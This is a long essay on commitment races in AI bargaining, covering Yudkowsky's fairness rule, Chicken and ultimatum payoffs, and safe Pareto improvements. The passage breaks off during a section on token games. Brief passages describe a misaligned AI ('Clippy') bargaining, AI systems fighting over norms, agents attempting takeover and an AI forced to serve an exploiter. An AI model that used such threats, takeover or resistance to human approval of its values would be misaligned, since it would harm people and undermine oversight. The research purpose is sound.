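Yudkowsky states his rule for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Many real bargains resemble this when neither side can go elsewhere. In an example from the Arbital wiki's page *ultimatum game*, the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale would give them $3,000 to share, which they lose if they can't agree on a price.

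Best-responders have a reason to race here, because whichever player commits first can get $9. If the proposer has already committed to keeping $9, a responder who takes the offer as given will accept $1. If the responder has first committed to refusing anything less than $9, a best-responding proposer will offer $9.

Now suppose A thinks $5 each is fair, and B demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demand is then worth just under 5/6 × $6 = $5 to B, who would have done slightly better by asking for $5. More generally, let f be the share that A considers fair for B, and let d be a larger demand. A accepts with probability

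p(d) = f/d − δ

where δ is a small positive number. On average B gets d × p(d) = f − dδ, which is always less than f. If A accepts the $6 demand 83% of the time, B expects $4.98 and A expects $3.32.

This probability depends on the size of the demand, not its history. The demand earns B less than $5 even if B fixed it long before A thought about the game, and it doesn't matter whether A learned of it by watching B or by running B's program. A therefore doesn't have to separate its observations from its computations or avoid finding out what B will do.

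A best-responder still can't follow the rule. Once B has demanded $6, A gets $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, yet the rule requires A to refuse sometimes. A may update its beliefs freely, but it has to keep to the rule even when that costs it money.

### The rule in Chicken

The same method works for Chicken if ε = 0.5 and both drivers regard mutual swerving, at −0.5 each, as fair. When A learns that B will dare, A dares slightly more than 5% of the time and otherwise swerves. B's expected payoff from daring is then slightly less than 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, so B would have done better to swerve. A gets about −1.45 on average, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but much better than crashing every time.

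Suppose some drivers dare whatever A's policy is, and the rest read the policy and choose their best reply.

| A's policy when the other driver dares | A's payoff against drivers who read its policy | A's payoff against drivers who always dare |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare, and dare against swervers too | 0 | −10 |
| Dare just over 5% of the time, and swerve with swervers | −0.5 | −1.45 |
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |

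Always daring is better than giving way only while fewer than 10% of drivers dare regardless, but the fairness rule remains better than giving way until about 53% do. An agent that follows the fairness rule can therefore be quite wrong about other drivers without losing much. This is a considerable advantage over a logically updateless agent whose policy depends on which side of 10% its prior falls.

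Advocates of such rules disagree about which opponents the rules should cover. According to *ultimatum game*, a proposer who faces a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time if somebody designed the robot. By contrast, nobody should refuse a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair". The broken lorry in Alice's game is like the field, and an exploiter would like to be mistaken for it. One advocate would apply the rule even to a stone with a threat written on it, arguing that opponents gain nothing from disguise if the rule ignores what is inside them. In the Chicken example, this would reduce A's payoff by 0.45 each time it met a real broken lorry.

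A also has to make its policy known. B can't tell from one meeting whether A dares 5% of the time or never, so B must be able to read A's program or learn from a long record of A's behavior.

### What an honest disagreement costs

B may sincerely believe that $6 is its fair share. A has no reliable way to tell this from greed, and the rule doesn't require it to. But the two then lose money because they disagree. When the total is S, the expected loss is S × (d − f)/d, ignoring the small δ. For $10 and an f of $5:

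| B's demand | Chance that A accepts | B expects | A expects | Expected loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A small disagreement costs the pair about twice the amount in dispute. If B thinks its fair share is $5.10, they lose about 20 cents on average, whereas a stricter rule of refusing every demand above $5 would have cost them the whole $10. But A bears almost all of the loss in the table, because the rule only requires that B do no better than it would have with a fair demand.

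Failing to agree may be much worse than getting nothing. Let b be what B gets if the bargain breaks down. To make the demand unprofitable, A must refuse with a probability just above

(d − f)/(d − b)

With b = 0 and a demand of $6, the chance of breakdown is 1/6, and in the Chicken example it is 5%. If breakdown means a fight that leaves each side with −$90, the chance falls to 1/96, because a worse fight can deter B with a smaller chance of happening. The pair's expected loss is therefore about $1.98, hardly more than before. Still, one in 96 such disputes ends in the fight, which agents might find hard to accept if the fight were a war.

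The calculation also requires A to know B's payoffs. If A thinks a fight would leave B with −$90 but B would really get −$4, demanding $6 is worth about $5.90 to B. B therefore has an incentive to hide how little it minds fighting. Yudkowsky suggested his rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. His rule accepts some waste to improve incentives, but finding out what the other side wants is still difficult.

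### Meeting below both ideas of fairness

Bargainers who can make counter-offers have options besides accepting an offer or walking away. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents, A and B, that can read each other's code. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each agent gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. B proposes to defect in one round while A cooperates in all four, which would give A 9 points and B 14. A would get one point more than if both always defected, but Yudkowsky thinks it should obviously refuse, because otherwise every agent that could read its code would offer it only this deal.

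If B honestly thinks that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair, A shouldn't accept that either. But A can accept 10 for itself and 11 for B. B then gets less than the 12 it would have had under A's idea of fairness, so it doesn't profit from disagreeing about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposes that each agent list outcomes that get steadily worse for the other side as they become more unfair to the agent making the list. The two work down their lists and hope to find an outcome they both accept before they reach total defection.

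Armstrong proposed that each player receive what the other considers its fair share, here 11 for A and 12 for B. Both do better than at 10 and 11. A commenter objected that a player's claim would then not affect its own payoff, so the player could hurt the other with an outrageous claim and lose nothing. A small penalty for greedier claims would fix this, and δ provides one in the ultimatum game. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

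An agent may decline to take part in such a procedure. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, imagines a misaligned AI system, Clippy, bargaining with an aligned one, Friendly. Clippy doesn't much mind conflict and is confident that Friendly will back down. If both agree to work down their lists, Friendly has less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but to trust this promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded in that case.

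### Two reasonable ideas of a fair share

When two people divide $10 and value money equally, half each is an obvious answer. Most bargains are less symmetrical. Suppose two players start from a disagreement point of (0, 0), meaning that both gain nothing if they fail to agree. If player 1 gains u₁, player 2 can gain at most

u₂ = 1 − u₁²

The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains. A small shift in one player's favour raises this product if that player's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. Here the product is u₁(1 − u₁²), which is largest when 3u₁² = 1, so player 1 gets about 0.577 and player 2 about 0.667.

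The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible gains. Here each player's maximum is 1, so their gains are equal, and solving u = 1 − u² gives each about 0.618.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Each insists on the rule that favours it | demands 0.618 | demands 0.667 |
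| Each gets what the other considers fair | 0.577 | 0.618 |

The demands in the third row can't both be met, because if player 1 gets 0.618, player 2 can get at most 0.618. If neither gives way, both get 0.

Each player could defend its rule without mentioning its own interests. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties of the main bargaining solutions. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both impartial between the players, and neither depends on the units in which a player measures its gains. Removing options that the players wouldn't have chosen can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. When better agreements become possible, the Nash solution may leave a player worse off, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution never does. The list also includes maximising the sum of the gains,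 which would give player 1 only 0.5 and player 2 0.75. None of the four solutions listed has all the properties that people have wanted.

Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems that go to war over these solutions assumes that each punishes the other heavily for asking too much. Under Yudkowsky's much milder rule, if player 1 asks for 0.618, player 2 accepts about 93% of the time, and both expect about 0.577. If they can arrange Armstrong's compromise instead, they get the payoffs in the last row, and each loses less than 0.05 compared with its own favourite solution. So players with sincere but conflicting norms may avoid disaster, provided they have in effect agreed on how to handle the conflict.

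### Refusing when refusal is disastrous

Parfit's threat-ignorer is an early relative of these rules. In one case, a slave acquires the disposition to ignore threats so that he can free himself from an islander with a bomb. The islander forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die.

Parfit (1984) concludes that it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, because it would very probably free him at little risk, but that it is irrational for him to act on it when he knows that refusal will kill him and help nobody. Parfit rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make oneself believe that it is. A theory may recommend a useful false belief, including one about rationality, and the belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true.

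The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied with a case in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has reason to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning has no good effect, since the robber already knew what the drug does, but Gauthier's view seems to count it as rational.

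Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* is closer to Gauthier's view, treating refusal of $4 with 17% probability as rational behaviour under a systematic theory, where others would see useful irrationality. For commitment races, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would have the agent acquire the disposition if it can. The danger is that an agent which shares Parfit's view of the act, and is free to reconsider, will give in at the last moment, and that others who foresee this will threaten it.

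Yudkowsky's rule also makes the fatal case rarer. Suppose the islander with the bomb values the coconut at 1 and his own life at a million. The other man then needs to refuse only about one time in a million to make the threat unprofitable, so he will almost always hand over the coconut and live. Parfit's argument still applies when he does refuse, but an agent loses much less by being disposed to refuse.

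### Would agents formed separately share a norm?

This works best if agents roughly agree on what is fair, and Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to do so. He devised timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who each knew the other was rational could do no better than defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever makes some move logically first in an ultimatum game leaves with $9. He expects capable agents to play so that neither can gain by being more sophisticated than the other.

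*ultimatum game* argues that fairness works as a Schelling point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it. An agent doesn't benefit from claiming less than others think it deserves, or from claiming more, since they will refuse often enough to cancel the gain. So everyone has a reason to estimate the fair share honestly.

This shows that a norm can sustain itself once most agents hold it, but not which norm they will hold. Suppose everyone thought that the proposer deserved $7 of the $10. Responders would accept a demand of $8 just under 7/8 of the time, proposers would gain nothing by asking for more than $7, and a responder who insisted on $5 would mostly lose money. The incentives would be as good as they are when everyone thinks the proposer deserves $5. Symmetry may lead every agent to the same answer in a symmetrical game, but it doesn't in the Nash and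 Kalai–Smorodinsky example.

According to the same page, nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles. Wei Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good one exists even in theory. He said he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He found it equally plausible that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or would end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and that he had been describing properties a solution would need.

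### Contesting the norm one level up

Soto argues that an opponent can use the same kind of incentive against A. A's policy is meant to give B an incentive to accept A's idea of fairness, but B can instead observe A's idea and punish A according to how far it is from B's own. If A then best-responds, it will adopt B's idea.

In the $10 example, suppose B thinks it deserves $7 and won't move. A, who thinks $5 is fair, accepts B's offer of $3 about 71% of the time and so expects $2.14. A would get the full $3 if it adopted B's norm, while B loses only a few cents by keeping its own norm instead of adopting A's. A therefore gains by giving in to a B that won't change, and B may have noticed this before choosing its norm.

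Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse all offers below $9 from an opponent foolish enough to compete over who is more sophisticated, and that the opponent would be worse off for it. Soto replied that whoever lost the money would be worse off too. He accepted that superintelligences could follow Yudkowsky's proposal and that enough of them might, but he saw no argument that this was likely. The principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and agents could disagree about it. A young superintelligence that believed most others were simulating it and best-responding would want to be stubborn.

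DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the rule, which he calls the Fair Policy, ends the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if those who don't will best-respond to it, and he finds neither assumption plausible. An agent that follows the Fair Policy doesn't adjust its demands to suit its opponents, since they could exploit that. Its opponents may reason the same way, decide that compromising would weaken their bargaining position, and commit just as firmly to a rule against being fair.

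He also doubts that competition will select one best way of bargaining. How well a method works depends on whom an agent meets, and agents that develop in different places may meet different opponents. Two agents might endorse the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation or which evidence they notice. Agents may also have to bargain over something important before they become very capable.

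The mixture of opponents matters even when most of them follow the rule. *ultimatum game* considers responders who accept $3 with 70% probability, which makes demanding $7 worth $4.90 to a proposer. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" that accepts $3 with 90% probability, the demand is worth more than $5 on average, and a proposer who can't tell the responders apart should make it. To protect themselves, the other responders would have to refuse more often, which would waste more money. A proposer who committed to $7 because it believed doves were common would not have been stupid, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

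These objections seem right about what the rule can guarantee, but they are weaker grounds for predicting widespread conflict. DiGiovanni himself expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But he would rather not depend on shared norms, and puts more hope in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that leave every player at least as well off.

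### What human behaviour suggests

People in ultimatum experiments behave a little like followers of Yudkowsky's rule. The acceptance rates below come from one experiment that *ultimatum game* reports.

| Proposer keeps | Responders who accepted | What the demand was worth | Acceptance under Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $6 | 79% | $4.74 | just under 83% |
| $7 | 45% | $3.15 | just under 71% |
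| $8 | 27% | $2.16 | just under 63% |
| $9 | 20% | $1.80 | just under 56% |

Greedy demands didn't pay, and responders punished the greediest ones much more severely than the rule requires. They were far more willing to accept $2 if they knew the experimenter had forbidden the proposer to offer more, so they weren't just reacting to the small share. But responders who scored highly on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would earn an average of about $5.52 from them, more than the $5 from an even split.

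Kokotajlo points out that cultures have, over history, developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without inviting exploitation, and that historians can study how well these ideas worked when cultures met. He also argues that real agents rarely start out as the pure bullies and cowards of his original essay, since evolution or learning has usually given them some defences against exploitation. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects advanced AI systems to do at least as well as humans, though he still treats commitment races as one of his main priorities.

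Dai was less encouraged by the human record. He noted that people give in to threats of hell and that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. An AI system that learned bargaining from humans, or deferred to them, might be no better at it. Exploitation could also become worse, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, while a future exploiter might demand that its victims build an AI system that serves it and let that system take over.

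The kidnapping example gives only limited support to the idea that norms are enough, because the government that suppresses kidnapping is much stronger than any kidnapper. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo observed that brutal threats and damaging fights happen among humans especially under anarchy, and that AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. Relations between great powers, or between peoples meeting for the first time, are probably a better guide than life under a working government.

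### Evidence on convergence

Stastny and colleagues ran one of the few experiments directly relevant to this question. They trained pairs of simple learning agents separately, then had agents from different pairs play each other. The agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. The researchers then used a game in which both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2 to each. An impartial agent could favour either, because the first option has the larger total and the second is more equal.

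Agents trained to pursue different ideas of the common good did much worse together in this game, and even those with the same idea did slightly worse. Some of the agents had no explicit idea of fairness. Separate runs of the same learning method led different pairs of them to settle on different outcomes, and agents from different pairs failed to coordinate when they met. In a more complicated game, some agents punished an opponent for trying to follow another fair rule, which they mistook for cheating.

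Each agent then received a set of acceptable norms and could switch norms when it detected a disagreement. Agents now failed to coordinate only if their sets had no norm in common. But when an agent that accepted either of two norms met an opponent that accepted only one of them, the agent always ended up following the opponent's norm. Flexibility made agents easier to exploit, as Soto's argument would predict.

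These agents were small, played simple games, and knew each other's payoffs. The results count against the idea that learning to cooperate automatically produces a shared norm, but we can infer little from them about agents that can reason about fairness and about each other. A better test would use much more capable systems from separate developers, in games where the standard bargaining solutions give different outcomes. Yudkowsky's view would look stronger if such systems reached agreement more often as they became more capable, without the stubborn ones gaining at the expense of the flexible ones, while Soto's view would look stronger if they only became better at defending incompatible norms.

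It would also help to know when agents fix their bargaining rules. Soto said he would think eventual coordination much more likely if he were convinced that agents wouldn't get stuck with trapped priors, which are early beliefs that keep an agent from using the evidence that would correct them. Researchers could look for trapped priors by checking whether systems that start with different expectations about their opponents still differ after long experience with the same opponents. Agreement among systems that learned from the same human writing would be weaker evidence, since they might have picked up a human convention that an agent with a different origin would have no reason to share.

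## Conditional commitments and protocols for limiting the damage

Agents that never agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on how to bargain, or on what will happen if their demands conflict. Several proposals for such agreements leave open who gets what and are meant to make early commitments less rigid or less harmful.

### Committing to a procedure

Early commitments often go wrong because the agent had its facts wrong when it committed. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Jesse Clifton suggested that agents could commit to a procedure instead of a demand. When two such agents met, they would agree on a model of the world based on what they knew by then, and apply an accepted bargaining solution to it, such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky.

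Suppose A and B will one day divide 10 units of a resource. A thinks that without a deal it would get 2 units and B would get nothing. Either solution would then split the 8 units that a deal adds equally, so A commits to demanding 6. B thinks that it would be the one to get 2 and also commits to demanding 6, so they can't agree. If both had committed to the procedure instead of a demand, they could have compared their evidence when they met. They might have found that each would get 2 without a deal, and settled on 5 each.

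Agents with this kind of commitment can keep learning about the world after making it. But they still have to choose a solution, which Clifton acknowledged is an equilibrium selection problem. They also need compatible ways of building the shared model, and one agent may have committed to an acceptable way that the other never thought of.

Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be reasonable, but asked how it would treat a cooperative agent that didn't want to agree on a model. Other commitments that had looked good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe. Clifton suggested adding a "deliberation module", which would weigh a partner's reasons for departing from the procedure and could allow an exception. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided that the module reasoned from general principles, since one that chose whatever had the best expected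 outcome would give in to threats like any other best-responder.

Another commenter thought conditions could solve the whole problem. An agent could attach "unless I meet an agent with commitment X" to its commitments, and it wouldn't need to have thought of X, as long as others could predict its reaction. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose the exceptions, and that thinking of the right ones may take a very long time. While it is thinking, it may realise that a certain type of opponent will threaten it whatever it commits to, and if it then makes an exception for that type, it has given in to the threat.

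Even one sensible-looking exception to a commitment can hurt a player in Chicken. Alice's policy of "dare, unless the other driver has committed to dare" earned her −1 against a predictor that could read her. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AI systems could each demand 60% of a resource unless they verify that the other has made an incompatible demand. Each might then make its demand unconditional because it expects others to exploit the exception by demanding more.

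Conditions therefore help much more with ignorance about the world than with knowledge about opponents. An agent needs empirical updatelessness, or a binding commitment with the same effect, to keep to the procedure after learning that the shared model favours its partner. It also needs some logical updatelessness to choose its exceptions without giving in to every stubborn opponent it thinks of. The commenter more or less accepted this, but replied that updateless theories had to solve that problem anyway.

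Agents can also race to commit to the procedure itself. If A commits early to the Nash solution and no other, a partner that would accept either solution has to accept A's. The flexible learning agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiment ended up in the partner's position.

### A steering wheel that comes back

Boomerang is a protocol that gives agents time to think after they have made a commitment. It needs a shared system for making commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each one arrived. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, after which the agent that made it confirms or withdraws it.

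In its author's example, each driver gets −100 if they crash. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −20. The tentative period lasts one minute.

1. Alice publishes a commitment to dare one second into the game. Bob doesn't see it in time and publishes the same commitment a second later.
2. Before the minute is up, each sends the system a hash of a final decision. A hash is a code that conceals a message but lets anyone check later that the sender hasn't changed it.
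3. Bob committed second, so the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's. He decides to withdraw if she doesn't. Alice can't make hers depend on his, and decides not to withdraw.
4. When the period has ended, both reveal their decisions. Alice's commitment becomes binding, Bob's lapses, and he swerves.

Bob does better with the conditional decision than by daring regardless, unless Alice is certain to withdraw. If r is the probability that she withdraws, the conditional decision is worth 10r − 20(1 − r) to him and daring regardless is worth 10r − 100(1 − r). Alice can't see his decision, so he can't scare her into withdrawing by choosing to dare regardless. She does better to stand firm if she thinks the chance that he will dare regardless is below 27%.

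Coming first is worth 30 points in this example, so drivers will still race to publish. The author accepts that race, and adds rules to stop others from starting later:

| How a driver might gain an advantage | The protocol's answer |
|---|---|
| End the tentative period early | Nobody can shorten it |
| Show the other driver the hidden decision | Anyone who knows the decision early can cancel the commitment |
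| Send the hidden decision at once, since haste suggests firmness | Drivers must wait a while before sending it |
| Announce the decision, then pay a trusted go-between to hide and submit it | None yet |

The first driver may have made a poor commitment, since she thought for only a second. Another rule therefore lets the drivers bargain during the tentative period. Bob might propose that they both stop, that he publicly call Alice the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. He would get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. Alice can make her withdrawal depend on whether Bob confirms this later promise. But she can also reject the offer and hope for a better one, so they are playing an ultimatum game with a time limit. The author suggests a deadline for offers, so that both drivers know which one is the last.

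A commitment deters little if its maker can withdraw it. Boomerang restores the deterrent when the minute is over, but mainly for whoever committed first, because everyone expects the second driver to back down. As the second driver, Bob would therefore like to commit outside the system, in a way that Alice would learn about before her minute ran out. The author regards preventing this as the hardest part of the proposal. For the system to work, agents would have to use it because everyone else did, and they might have to punish commitments made elsewhere. They would probably accept the system more readily before they knew which of them would usually be fastest.

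Hiding a decision also doesn't help against someone who can predict it. If Alice can run Bob's program, she will know whether he is going to dare, and if he is, she should withdraw. Bob then gains by being a driver who dares even when he comes second, so the two are racing in logical time again. Drivers who can't predict each other need neither kind of updatelessness to use Boomerang. Parties in acausal bargaining can't use Boomerang because they have no shared system or clock.

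### Keeping the demands and replacing the fight

Agents could instead keep their incompatible demands and change what happens when those demands clash. Two drivers playing Chicken may not agree to a seemingly simpler solution, a contract to toss a coin for who dares. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each driver may expect to dare while the other swerves, in which case neither would sign. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between having two people play Chicken and giving them $5 each, where the better option depends on how they would have played.

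A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this question because nobody does worse under it, however they would have played. The first formal definition comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Each player leaves the game to a representative, such as a negotiator or a program, and can't say how the representative will play. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G, and let uᵢ be the payoff to the original player i. A game G′ is an SPI on G if, for every player i,

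uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or refrain and use the army only for defence. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. A country could also send only its leader, without raising an army, but an opponent with an army would then invade, so by default neither country does this.

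Under the SPI, both governments tell their negotiators to use only leaders and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as the war.

| What the negotiators choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the negotiators' new instructions | What the countries then really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
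| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The negotiators face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The argument assumes only that they never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If both would have demanded the desert, they still do, but no war follows. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one game in 16 on average. Replacing war with the peaceful outcome raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these figures to accept the change.

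The artificial payoffs are essential because negotiators who treated a clash as harmless would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed, for a payoff of 2, would then be worse off.

Each government must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because if one country sends an army and the other sends only a leader, the first gains 5 and the second loses 5. Programs that can read each other can do this directly. Each follows the new rules if the other program is analogous, and otherwise sends its army to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can arise in a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one. The proof assumes that default play already gives each player at least what it would get if the others did their best to minimize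 its payoff.

Sometimes only one side has to change. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first is tempted to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to choose between projects as if it were still stealing. Guarding then becomes pointless, and both owners gain at least 1 in every case.

A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something the agent itself doesn't mind losing, so that threateners will target that instead. The successor concedes as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued.

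### A cheaper crash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build SPIs from programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default that makes whatever demands its owner likes. If both sides' programs can renegotiate, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. For example, two countries on the brink of war might, instead of fighting, hold a lottery for the territory in which each wins with the probability that it would have won the war.

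Renegotiation can make a conflict less destructive without preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical case in which two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then each attempts a takeover and the device isn't used.

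Suppose two drivers in Chicken have both committed to dare, which would give them −10 each. Both would prefer to swerve for −0.5 each (with ε = 0.5). But if A writes this fallback into its program, B does better by daring and getting −0.5 than by giving way for −1, so A has weakened B's reason to give way. A can more safely offer a fallback worth only −1 to B, since B then gains nothing by daring against a driver who is sure to dare.

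DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can guarantee themselves at least the Pareto meet minimum, the least that each player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In Chicken it is −1 each, as if each driver had conceded completely to the other. The updateless drivers who each put the risk at 5% would still commit to dare, but they would each lose one point instead of ten.

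With the fallback in place, a driver gets either 0 or −1 by daring and either −0.5 or −1 by swerving. A driver who takes the fallback into account will therefore always dare, however likely it thinks a clash is. Two drivers who would both have swerved and got −0.5 now both dare and get −1. This gives each driver a reason to refuse the fallback, though it doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for fixed defaults.

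Agents therefore need to choose their demands as if the fallback weren't there. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that asks everyone for 60%, whether or not they take part, satisfies participation independence. But it fails foreknowledge independence if it asks for 60% only because it hopes to meet participants, and would otherwise have asked for 50%. Researchers haven't settled which condition agents need.

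Either condition requires a small amount of updatelessness. If A runs B's program and finds that B will accept a fallback, A must not raise its demand in response. A learned that B will accept by computing it, so A must be logically updateless about this one fact, though it can update on everything else. If both agents fix their demands before reading anything, participation independence holds automatically.

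### Whether each side would join

A fallback is useless if the parties can't agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both owners get 0. Each assistant might then name its own favourite slot as the fallback, and they would again fail to agree.

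Under the proposed solution, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes. An assistant can list its favourite slot and every slot that is no better than that one for either owner. Both lists then include the third slot, so the meeting takes place. The lists must also depend on each other, because an assistant that always listed the third slot might end up there with a partner who would have accepted a better slot for the assistant's owner.

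According to the main theorem, each player weakly prefers a program that secures the Pareto meet minimum to an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Adding the extra outcomes has no effect if the other program rejects them and does no harm if it accepts them. The theorem requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish it for adding them.

That assumption has a known weakness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the current algorithm can be exploited because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. An agent could instead withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it. The group thinks this repair is probably straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. Until it does, the theorem is weak evidence that self-interested agents would join.

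The players must also know one another's payoffs and be able to read one another's programs exactly. They must verify how a program would have responded to programs it never played against, since otherwise they can't tell whether it has raised its demands. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes some of these requirements by building safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards.

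The theorem also assumes that players commit independently, whereas in a commitment race each player tries to make commitments that the other will learn about. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without this assumption, but it still wants to check this because moving first changes the incentives. If the second mover has less reason to join an SPI, agents might have to adopt SPIs early. Surrogate goals arguably have to be adopted before any other bargaining commitment, so that the agent setting the demands already cares about the new target and has a reason not to ask for too much.

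So agents again face some time pressure, although an agent that adopts a fallback early takes nothing from the others. Other hasty commitments could do more damage by ruling out SPIs altogether. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

Agents could also race to commit to the fallback they like best. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to improve on the Pareto meet minimum, so this part of the bargaining problem remains. But if the guarantee holds, each driver in Chicken would be competing for at most one point above that minimum, compared with the nine points the guarantee saves each of them.

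### Payments and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use token games instead. The players first agree what they will really do for each combination of written moves, then write their moves on paper. They design the agreement so that the paper game has the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs, and they are therefore not tempted to dare more often.

In one version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 9, a driver who dares against a swerver gets 5 to the other's 1, and two swervers get 3 each. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so normally it never happens. The token game changes every payoff v to v/2 + 2.5:

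| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second really concedes, and the first pays 3 of the resulting 8.

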